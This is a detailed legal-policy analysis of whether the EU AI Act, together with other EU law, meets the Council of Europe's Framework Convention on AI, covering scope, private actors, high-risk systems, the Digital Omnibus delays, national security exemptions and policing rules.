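# Does the EU AI Act satisfy the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI?

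## What the Convention requires and how compliance can be judged

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. All 27 member states of the European Union belong to it, but it is separate from the EU and is easily confused with two EU institutions, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. On 5 September 2024, in Vilnius, it opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"), whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States and the EU can become parties, which commits them to keeping AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024).

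Unlike the Convention, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, resembles the EU's rules on machinery or toys. It sets conditions for putting a product on the market and using it, and has been in force since 1 August 2024. The Act grades AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices and places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Lighter transparency duties cover chatbots and AI-generated content, and most other software is subject to few or no duties. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it professionally. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of them, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, while the Convention has 36 short articles (Parona 2025,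 *The CoE Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*).

### From negotiation to ratification

A Council of Europe committee set out possible elements of a treaty in December 2021, and its successor negotiated the text between June 2022 and March 2024. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Eleven observer states from outside the organisation also took part, including the United States, Japan and Canada, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry. The Explanatory Report, the drafters' commentary on the Convention, lists them (Council of Europe, 2024).

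EU legislators were writing the AI Act in the same years, and accounts differ on which text shaped the other. According to ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, the EU needed a treaty that would not conflict with the Act's risk-based model. *Brussels Side-Effect* also describes the EU actively working to bring the treaty into line with the Act. Parona cites a scholar who thinks the influence ran mostly from the treaty to the Act, because the Act's drafts gained many references to human rights between 2021 and 2023. These accounts are compatible, and in both the negotiators tried to make the texts fit. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence that EU law will deliver what the treaty requires.

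The European Parliament consented to ratification of the Convention on 11 March 2026 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament summary of the same text). The Council of the European Union approved the treaty on 21 April (*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). By September, the treaty had 21 signatures and one party, the EU (Council of Europe, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026).

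The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed no other ratification and no date of entry into force. According to that record, websites that report the treaty as in force are wrong. Because the Council of the EU decided that only the EU should join, the three ratifications will have to come from Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Fifteen of these countries have signed. Until enough of them ratify, any verdict on EU law is a forecast of whether it will comply when the treaty takes effect.

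### Two questions in one clause

Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's Decision provides for the Convention to be implemented "exclusively through" the AI Act "and other relevant Union acquis, where applicable". The *acquis* is the existing body of EU law. The Decision lists as examples the directives on equal treatment, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act for online platforms, the regulation on political advertising, and the law on product safety and defective products.

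Under the clause, an assessor can ask whether the AI Act alone meets the requirements of an article of the Convention, or whether EU law as a whole does. Critics and defenders of the EU often answer different questions. The EU's compliance depends on EU law as a whole, because Article 1(2) of the Convention allows "horizontal measures that apply irrespective of the type of technology used". A gap in the AI Act is therefore not a breach if the GDPR fills it. How well the Act meets the requirements alone still matters, since the Council calls it the main implementing law and the EU's declaration on private actors relies on it first.

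The word "exclusively" also means that the EU has chosen not to rely on national law to show that it complies. The Convention does not prescribe the level at which a party must legislate, so other parties could count a Spanish or Polish statute towards compliance. The EU's choice could matter in fields where it has little power of its own, such as education.

### How strict the standard is

Article 1(2) obliges each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". The EU can rely largely on the word "maintain", because its law was in place before it ratified. The Explanatory Report (paragraphs 16 to 21) states that existing measures may suffice as well as new ones, and that guidance, case law, administrative practice and industry agreements can all qualify. Parties must grade their measures by the severity and probability of harm, but each decides how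 to balance the competing interests. The report also states that a party should assess the risks in a given context before deciding whether its rules need to change.

That test is quite hard to fail, but Article 4 is stricter. It requires measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with the human rights obligations a party already has, which the drafters described in paragraph 38 as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". A party can choose its measures but is responsible for the outcome, so a well-made statute is not enough if it leaves rights unprotected in practice. The benchmark is still existing law, as paragraph 13 disclaims any intention to create new human rights. For the EU, the closest benchmark is its own Charter of Fundamental Rights.

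How far the result standard extends is open to argument. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) write in *Regulating AI from Europe*, in a passage Parona quotes, that the Convention "includes, essentially, obligations of result". This seems too broad, because paragraph 38 comments on Article 4 and the verbs in other articles vary a good deal. Under Article 8, parties must "ensure" that adequate transparency and oversight requirements are in place. Under Article 5, they "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. Under Article 12, they "promote" reliability "as appropriate", so a party does not breach that article just because reliability is not achieved. Article 13 only calls on parties to enable test environments.

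The Explanatory Report says in its opening lines that it is not binding, so both its generous paragraphs and its strict one are only aids to interpretation. Article 27(2) of the Convention lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves, but "without prejudice to its full application with other Parties", so if Norway ratified the Convention and complained, the EU could not reply that its own law takes precedence.

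### Who will judge

The Convention does not set up a court or let individuals complain to an international body. Its Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, consults periodically and can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text. According to the drafters, the recommendations are not binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the Conference will set. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference.

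The Council of the European Union instructed its negotiators to seek 27 votes for the EU in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. Even if all twenty other signatories ratified and had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, a majority in the body that reviews its compliance. The others have leverage because the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force. If the EU does not get 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that member states join the Convention alongside the EU.

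The EU's Court of Justice could interpret the AI Act in the light of the Convention, because treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It is doubtful that the court would let individuals rely directly on the Convention, because its provisions are so general.

### A check in four steps

With no tribunal to settle the matter, a claim that the EU complies or does not comply is only as good as the reasoning behind it. A careful assessor would take each complaint through four questions:

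1. Is the activity within the Convention's scope?
2. What does the relevant duty demand, given its verb and its qualifications?
3. Which EU rule answers that duty, in the AI Act or elsewhere, and does the rule apply yet?
4. If something is missing, is it a shortfall or a shared gap?

A shortfall is something the Convention requires but EU law does not provide. A shared gap is an area where neither the Convention nor the AI Act provides protection, and the usual example is national security. A shared gap may be a serious fault in both texts, but it does not put the EU in breach of the Convention.

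Digital literacy is a useful test case because the EU recently weakened its law on it. Article 20 of the Convention obliges parties to "encourage and promote" digital literacy and skills "for all segments of the population". The original Article 4 of the AI Act obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has required them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The legislators cited the burden on smaller firms. Both versions of Article 4 cover only staff and others who operate AI systems for the firm. For everyone else, the EU relies on training offers, competence frameworks and schools. These measures are limited, but the weakened EU law still meets the treaty, because Article 20 demands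 little and its drafters accepted non-binding measures.

The table applies the same questions to six duties that attract comparatively little dispute. Timing complicates several of them. According to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that the Act's transparency duties kept their general date of 2 August 2026, with a limited exception.

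| Duty in the Convention | What parties must do | Main EU rules | Do they apply yet? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and oversight (Art. 8) | Ensure adequate requirements, including on identifying AI-generated content | AI Act, Art. 50 (chatbots, generated content) and Arts 13–14 (high-risk systems) | Art. 50 generally yes; Arts 13–14 from December 2027 | Met in part; possible temporary shortfall |
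| Non-discrimination (Art. 10) | Take measures towards equality and against existing inequalities | Equality directives; AI Act, Art. 10 (data quality) | Directives yes; Art. 10 from December 2027 | Largely met |
| Data protection (Art. 11) | Protect privacy and personal data, with effective safeguards | GDPR | Yes | Met |
| Reliability (Art. 12) | Promote it, as appropriate | Product safety law; AI Act, Art. 15 (accuracy, security) | Product safety law yes; Art. 15 from December 2027 | Met, though the main rule is late |
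| Test environments (Art. 13) | Enable them, as appropriate | AI Act, Arts 57–60 (regulatory sandboxes, real-world testing) | In force, as amended in July 2026 | Met |
| Digital literacy (Art. 20) | Encourage and promote it for everyone | AI Act, Art. 4; public programmes | Yes | Met, by a low standard |

Data protection is the Convention requirement that EU law meets most easily, and the drafters named the GDPR as an example of the kind of law they had in mind. Timing could be a problem for the EU on transparency. If the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, eight months before the Act's transparency and human-oversight rules for hiring or welfare systems. In the meantime, the EU would have to rely on its other laws, mainly the GDPR, to meet the transparency duty. It could also reply that its first report would not be due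 until 2029.

Non-discrimination is more complicated than the table suggests. One of the two directives that the Council cites covers race and ethnic origin. The other covers further grounds, such as age and disability, but only in employment and occupation, so neither covers a lending algorithm that marks down older applicants. This seems to be a gap in both EU law and the Convention, rather than EU law falling short of the Convention, because Article 10(1) refers to discrimination that "international and domestic law" already prohibits. But Article 10(2) also calls for measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities", and the Convention's Explanatory Report states that only banning less favourable treatment does not go far enough. The EU's best example of such a measure is a recent change in the Digital Omnibus. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data where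 strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extended this permission to providers and deployers of AI generally.

### What the EU and its commentators claim

The Council of the European Union says the Convention's scope and provisions "coincide to a large extent" with the AI Act. It says this to explain why the member states should not conclude the Convention themselves. The EU alone may conclude a treaty that could affect common EU rules, and extensive overlap is the way to show that a treaty could. The Council's wording also implies that the overlap is incomplete. The European Commission had made a stronger claim in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which calls the Convention a "common minimum standard" and goes through its principles one by one, describing them as "already covered by the AI Act". The proposal matches the two texts by topic but does not examine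 how far each rule extends or when it starts to apply.

In *Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and its global implications*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Sentinella says the treaty will bring no additional burden for people familiar with the AI Act, because the Act "goes above and beyond". This is sound advice for a company, because the Act is far more detailed than the Convention and carries fines. It is less convincing for duties that fall on public authorities. Parona points out that the Convention's article on democratic institutions, judicial independence and public debate reflects a perspective missing from the Act. For that article, the Commission's case rests on EU law as a whole, specifically the Digital Services Act and the rules on political advertising.

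Parona considers the two texts complementary. They share a definition of AI, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a set of principles and a risk-based method. The Convention addresses rights and democracy more fully, while the Act adds precise requirements and authorities that can enforce them. Article 16(4) of the Convention requires each party to assess the need to ban uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. Parona expects some friction here, because a national authority might want to ban a system that the Act permits. Under the Council's later Decision, however, the member states are not to be parties, so the assessment falls to the EU. In July 2026 the EU added AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to the Act's list of prohibited practices, which is some evidence that it has made such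 an assessment.

De Conca argues in *Retroactive Implementation* that the Act is not a suitable means of implementing the Convention. Product safety law, in this view, deals with hazards that technical and procedural measures can remove, and most human rights violations cannot be removed that way. De Conca adds that the Act relies heavily on technical standards and gives individuals no rights of their own. The last point is slightly overstated, since Article 86 of the Act entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The argument is a strong objection to relying on the AI Act alone, but it does not by itself prove a breach, because the Convention lets parties choose their instruments and the EU has other laws. However, Article 4 of the Convention requires those laws to protect people's rights in practice, including where the AI Act does not apply.

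## Which public bodies, companies and AI systems are covered

The Convention covers activities within the lifecycle of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3(1) requires parties to apply the whole Convention to such activities by public authorities and by private actors acting on their behalf. For other private actors, parties must "address risks and impacts", either by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the substantive duties, or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

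The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report interprets "public authority" broadly, as any entity of public law from a municipality to a supranational body, so both national ministries and the European Commission count. A company falls under the same rule when it exercises official powers or provides a service under contract to an authority. For other private actors, the report states that addressing risks means more than acknowledging them, but it accepts administrative and even voluntary measures.

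### How the private sector got its own rule

Under Article 4 of the first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), parties would have applied the treaty "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The draft also named rights for people affected by AI-informed decisions, who could learn that a system had substantially informed a decision about them, ask a human to review it, and know when they were dealing with a machine. A January 2023 version, described in *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, kept the common rule for public and private actors. The working draft of July 2023 dropped both that rule and the named rights. According to ENSURED, far fewer private-sector representatives attended the plenary meetings after that draft came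 out.

The scope stayed open for another eight months. In December, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three options. Option A covered everyone alike. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and asked parties to take "appropriate steps" on private entities. Option C covered everyone in principle but let parties address private-sector risks progressively. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. The EU wanted to include companies by default and let parties opt out. The closed drafting group produced the final wording at the very end. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, complained that the plenary had not meaningfully discussed it.

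Ævarsdóttir called the result an "à la carte" system, and the draft opinion in the same report called it "a significant loophole". Human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors, and private firms build and run many AI systems. Civil-society groups had warned in an open letter that excluding companies would give them "a blank check". The Assembly still approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*.

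*Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, describes the outcome as an opt-in that leaves "notable gaps". Parties can choose whether to apply Chapters II to VI, but Article 3(1)(b) requires all of them to take some action. That requirement may achieve little in a country reluctant to regulate, since voluntary measures can satisfy it. The criticism does not apply to the EU, however, because the EU has promised to apply the Convention's principles and obligations fully to private actors, as the draft opinion urged member states to do.

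### What the EU declared

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations. Norway applies Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors without conditions. Ukraine instead chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the same chapters to companies and other private bodies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Under the wording that the Council of the European Union approved, other EU law "may also apply".

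The EU's declaration mentions only supply and use, which looks narrow beside the Convention's idea of a lifecycle. The drafters meant to cover everything from design to retirement, and their examples include planning, data collection, development and testing. But the declaration's wording can also be read as describing the companies, in which case everything such a company does with AI would count, including design. The AI Act's duties also apply before the sale, since providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks and check training data while building them.

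Some developers still fall outside the Act. Article 2(1)(a), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service in the Union. Suppose a firm in Lyon builds a worker-monitoring system solely for customers outside the EU. It places nothing on the EU market, even though it designs and trains the system in France and that work is part of the system's lifecycle. The GDPR governs the personal data the firm uses, but not the system itself.

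The EU cannot rely on the wording of its declaration here, because a declaration sets out how a party will meet its duty, and the Convention permits no reservations except one for federal states. This looks like a possible but modest shortfall, because the treaty leaves unclear how far a party must address harm abroad. The EU could amend its declaration at any time, but it would also need a rule that covers the exporter.

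### Research

Both texts exempt research, but under different conditions. Article 3(3) of the Convention exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, whatever their potential for harm.

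The Act and the Convention usually lead to the same result. They differ when a laboratory trains a model on leaked medical records, which can violate privacy without any real-world test, or when a university runs a finished profiling system on real people purely for a study. The Convention probably applies to both cases and the Act to neither, but the GDPR fills most of the gap because both involve personal data. EU law offers less protection when the harm does not come from the use of personal data, for instance if researchers flood a political forum with machine-written posts to see whether opinions shift. The EU would then depend on platform rules and research ethics.

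### Systems outside the high-risk list

The main dispute about coverage concerns AI systems in everyday use. Most duties in the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if Annex III lists its use. The annex lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and migration. The 47 recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* do not mention any change to the list.

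Even a listed system can leave the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement;
- prepares the ground for an assessment.

Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. For other systems, the provider itself judges that the system qualifies, documents its assessment and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus simplified the registration but kept it.

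The provider has to separate the risk of the tool from the risk of the decision it feeds into, which is difficult. Software that sorts benefit claims into complete and incomplete looks procedural, but a claimant whose file is missorted may wait months for money. The Convention has no comparable exemption, since its only test is whether the system could interfere with rights.

Article 16 of the Convention requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems do much of this through the risk management process in Article 9. Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system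 and what they will do if something goes wrong.

The duty in Article 27 applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Operators of critical infrastructure are exempt, and so are ordinary private employers, even when they use AI to decide whom to hire or dismiss. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky processing, but it did not extend the duty to more deployers.

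Paragraph 107 of the Explanatory Report gives the EU a good defence. It accepts that a party may set risk categories in its regulation and require operators to assess risks only for "certain pre-defined categories" of systems. The AI Act takes much the same approach, and the Explanatory Report lists it among the texts taken into account in the drafting. On this reading, the AI Act can leave most systems without a formal assessment and still comply with Article 16, provided that its categories reflect the real risks.

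But paragraph 107 is a comment on Article 16 and does not reduce the Convention's other duties. The Zero Draft tied some obligations to "significant" and "unacceptable" levels of risk, but the negotiators later dropped those levels. Without a high-risk category, the Convention's general duties on human rights, transparency, accountability and equality apply to every system in scope, and no provider can escape them by reclassifying its product. However, these duties are vague, and it is hard to tell from the text what they require of a particular system.

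The absence of an AI Act duty therefore proves little by itself. There is a shortfall where an unlisted system can seriously affect rights and no other EU rule deals adequately with the risk. One possible case is biased tools for scoring applications for public permits or licences. In recital 9 of the Omnibus, the EU's legislators write that such tools can restrict rights or keep groups out of public services, and they give them as an example of AI outside the high-risk category. They responded by widening the permission to use sensitive data against bias, but stated that nobody is required to look for bias.

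An authority that uses such a tool is subject to the whole Convention. EU law only indirectly requires it to look for bias, through the GDPR's impact assessment and the ban on racial discrimination. That may be enough for a fishing licence, but it is harder to defend for a permit that someone needs to earn a living.

Harm to democracy is even harder to fit into EU law. For example, a ministry might use AI to summarise thousands of responses to a public consultation, and the summary might drop minority views. Annex III covers systems meant to influence elections and voting, but not a summarising system like this, and data protection law protects individuals. The EU would have to argue that the risk is too small to need a specific rule.

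### A landlord's screening tool

Suppose a private landlord buys software that scores applicants and rejects those below a threshold. The Convention applies because the score can affect privacy, equality and access to a home. For private actors like this one, the EU's commitment is set out in its declaration. If a city had hired the company to allocate social housing, the company would be acting for a public authority, and the whole Convention would apply directly.

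The AI Act's high-risk list does not include private renting itself, so whether a tenant-scoring tool is high-risk depends on what the score measures. If it predicts whether an applicant can pay, it probably counts as an assessment of creditworthiness, which Annex III lists. Recital 58 mentions that such scores can affect people's access to services such as housing. The tool also profiles applicants, so the provider cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3), and the landlord has to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27.

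The software might instead predict which applicants will be quiet neighbours, using past disputes, the length of earlier tenancies and the tone of the application letter. This version appears to fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties would not apply, even though a rejected applicant still loses the flat. If it also uses unrelated behaviour, such as old social media posts, it might fall under the Act's ban on social scoring, which also covers companies.

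Most of the protection for applicants in this version comes from other EU law. The GDPR requires the landlord to inform applicants, restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and requires an impact assessment where such profiling leads to decisions that significantly affect people. That assessment covers much of what Article 16 requires of the landlord. The duty to carry it out does not bind the software company in the same way if the company only supplies the tool, so no one is required to test the score for accuracy before it goes on sale.

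The EU's race equality directive expressly covers housing, and a 2004 directive covers sex discrimination in goods and services. For age, religion and sexual orientation, the shared gap identified earlier also exists in housing, because the Convention relies on existing prohibitions. The EU's position is weaker on disability, because it is a party to the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which prohibits all discrimination on that ground. A tool that marks down disabled applicants could therefore expose a real shortfall. The EU's best reply would be that the UN treaty binds it only within its powers and that national law covers the rest, but this is hard to reconcile with its decision to implement the Council of Europe's Convention exclusively through EU law.

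### When the duties begin

A tenant screened today gets even less from the AI Act, because none of its main high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed them. The postponement covers both the duties on providers and the fundamental rights impact assessment. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

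| High-risk systems | Date in the 2024 Act | Position after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems in general | Only after a significant design change | Same rule, tied to the later start of the duties |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | No change announced in the recitals |

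The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category for products. AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery moves to its own sectoral rules, with matching AI requirements due by 2 August 2028. These changes mostly concern physical safety and have little bearing on the Convention.

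The rules for existing systems matter more. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that a provider who has placed one unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without further certification. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and still be selling it to new employers in 2032. Regular updates will probably bring many products under the Act, but the rule gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

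The Convention contains no such exemption. It covers the lifecycle of AI systems, including operation and monitoring, so a party's duties extend to systems that have been running for years. If the treaty took effect in spring 2027, public authorities could use existing welfare AI systems for more than three years without the Act's rules on human oversight, data quality and documentation. The Act's bans, the GDPR and the equality directives would still apply and might satisfy the Convention for simpler systems, but they do not replace the Act's requirements on accuracy and design. Any shortfall should end by August 2030 for public authorities, but there is no final date for companies, although the EU has promised to apply the Convention to them through the AI Act.

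## National security, defence and policing

The AI Act's starting dates make little difference to intelligence services and armed forces, because the Act excludes AI that serves only their purposes. The Convention also exempts this work, but in looser terms. The EU would fall short of the Convention here only if the Act excluded something that the Convention covers.

### The two exclusions side by side

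| | Convention, Article 3 | AI Act, Article 2(3) |
|---|---|---|
| National security | A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities "related to" protecting its national security interests | The Act does not apply to systems that someone supplies or uses "exclusively" for national security |
| Defence | "Matters relating to national defence" are outside the scope | The same rule covers "military" and "defence" purposes |
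| Condition | National security activities must respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions; no condition for defence | None |
| Private contractors | Same treatment as state bodies | Same treatment as state bodies |

The Convention's exemption for activities "related to" national security is wider than the AI Act's exclusion of systems used "exclusively" for it. Suppose a port authority uses one camera system both to catch smugglers and to watch for saboteurs. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the Convention covers such a system insofar as it serves purposes other than national security, so it covers the work against smuggling, but a party may exclude the watch for saboteurs. Under recital 24 of the AI Act, a company that sells a system for both purposes must make it comply with the Act.

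The word "exclusively" constrains suppliers more than agencies. Under the same recital, a security service can take a product made for police or civilian customers and use it outside the Act, with or without modification. The Act and the treaty therefore exclude almost the same range of the agencies' own work, though the Act covers suppliers more broadly than the treaty requires.

The Act's exclusion may be wider than the Convention's for military work abroad. In a briefing on the draft Act, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether "military purposes" would include peacekeeping, post-conflict stabilisation or helping other countries fight terrorism. The exclusion probably does cover such missions, because a recital in the final Act justifies it partly by the EU's common defence policy, which includes them. The Convention exempts only "national defence", and soldiers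 who use AI to screen civilians at a checkpoint on another continent are not obviously defending their own country. But the Convention's drafters took the phrase from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit, and they probably meant the whole military field. Any shortfall in the Act on this point is small and uncertain.

### Does the Act need a human rights condition?

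The Explanatory Report states that, under Article 3(2), a security measure that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where the relevant treaty requires it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Every EU member state must already meet these tests under the European Convention on Human Rights, and individuals can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. Repeating the tests in the Act would add little. Setting conditions for intelligence services would also be awkward for the EU, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The absence of the Article 3(2) condition from the Act is therefore not a shortfall.

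The national security exemptions still leave people less protected in practice. A person can complain to the European Court of Human Rights only after an interference with their rights, and only if they learn of it, whereas the Act's duties on testing, documentation and human oversight apply before a system harms anyone. Neither the Act nor the Convention imposes these duties on security services, which is the clearest gap they share.

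EU case law narrows the gap somewhat. In October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies retain data about their customers. The Court rejected the governments' argument that national security put these laws beyond the reach of EU law. Vogiatzoglou (2024) explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the Court confined the exception to what state bodies do without involving private companies. The Court also allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only when there is a serious threat to national security. It required a human to re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone, a duty for security AI that comes from neither the Act nor the Convention.

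Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law, because it exempts security work "regardless of the type of entity" that carries it out. This somewhat overstates the conflict, since the Court was interpreting a directive on privacy in communications, and legislators may give a new law a narrower scope than an old one. Vogiatzoglou makes a stronger point about the GDPR, which also exempts national security. The 2020 judgment limits that exemption, so data protection law still applies when, for example, an internet provider collected the data that an intelligence service later analyses.

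The Court also defined national security as covering activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. A threat to national security differs in nature and seriousness from the general risk of crime, even serious crime. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply this distinction reliably, especially a developer who must decide before selling a product whether it serves national security or public security. This uncertainty leaves room for a government to try to extend the exemption to border management.

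### The case against blanket exemptions

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, objected to the national security exemption during the negotiations. Its paper, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, starts from the European Convention on Human Rights, which treats national security as a ground for restricting certain rights. States must justify each restriction, and the European Court of Human Rights gives them some leeway but no blanket exception. CINGO saw no reason why a treaty applying the same rights to AI should exempt national security entirely. It proposed either omitting any mention of national security or treating it as a ground for restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate.

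Ævarsdóttir took up the second proposal in the report for the Parliamentary Assembly. The suggested wording would let a party restrict the Convention where the activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence, and would remove the separate defence exclusion. The Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty already takes a similar approach, covering data processing for national security but allowing exceptions. The Convention's final text kept both exclusions. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at ECNL, who called the wording of the treaty's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it raised serious questions about whether they could be enforced.

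States defend the exemption mainly in the official texts. Recital 24 cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work and the national rules that govern it. For military AI, it describes public international law as the more appropriate framework. The Explanatory Report adds that existing human rights treaties continue to apply. GPPi considers the exemption a compromise that was "politically necessary" for broad participation.

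The reply about existing treaties is fairly good for the 27 EU member states, which are all subject to the European Court of Human Rights. It is weaker for countries such as Canada and Japan, which, as CINGO pointed out, are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. It also does not explain why security services should be exempt from preventive duties. These are good objections to the Framework Convention, but they do not mean that the EU is in breach of it.

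### Police, migration and border authorities

Under paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report, the Convention covers "all regular law enforcement activities", including work against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. Parties may take account of the specific features of policing, migration, border control and asylum, but they cannot exempt these fields. The AI Act also covers them, with some special rules.

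The best-known rule concerns live face recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a database. The Act bans police from using it in public places, with exceptions for three purposes. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, they are:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
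- locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law that allows such use. The police must assess the impact on fundamental rights beforehand and get advance approval for each operation from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone.

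The Convention bans no practice, although Amnesty International wanted it to rule out public face recognition. It only obliges parties to assess whether they need bans. The Act's exceptions to its ban on police use of live face recognition in public places are therefore compatible with the Convention. Under recital 19, border control areas and prisons do not count as public places, so the ban does not apply to live recognition at a passport desk. It also does not apply to searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk.

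Other special rules limit what the public can learn. Police, migration and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. This fits Article 14 of the Convention, which requires parties to provide information to authorised bodies, but to affected people only "where appropriate and applicable". Deployers must normally tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For law enforcement, the Act refers instead to the EU's data protection directive for police, which lets states delay or withhold information where necessary and proportionate. An asylum seeker whose case does not involve law enforcement should still get the normal notice, but only from December 2027.

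To guard against false matches, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. The special rule that is hardest to defend lets EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. One trained person must still oversee the system, which is probably enough for the Convention, since its drafters wanted human review but did not specify how many reviewers.

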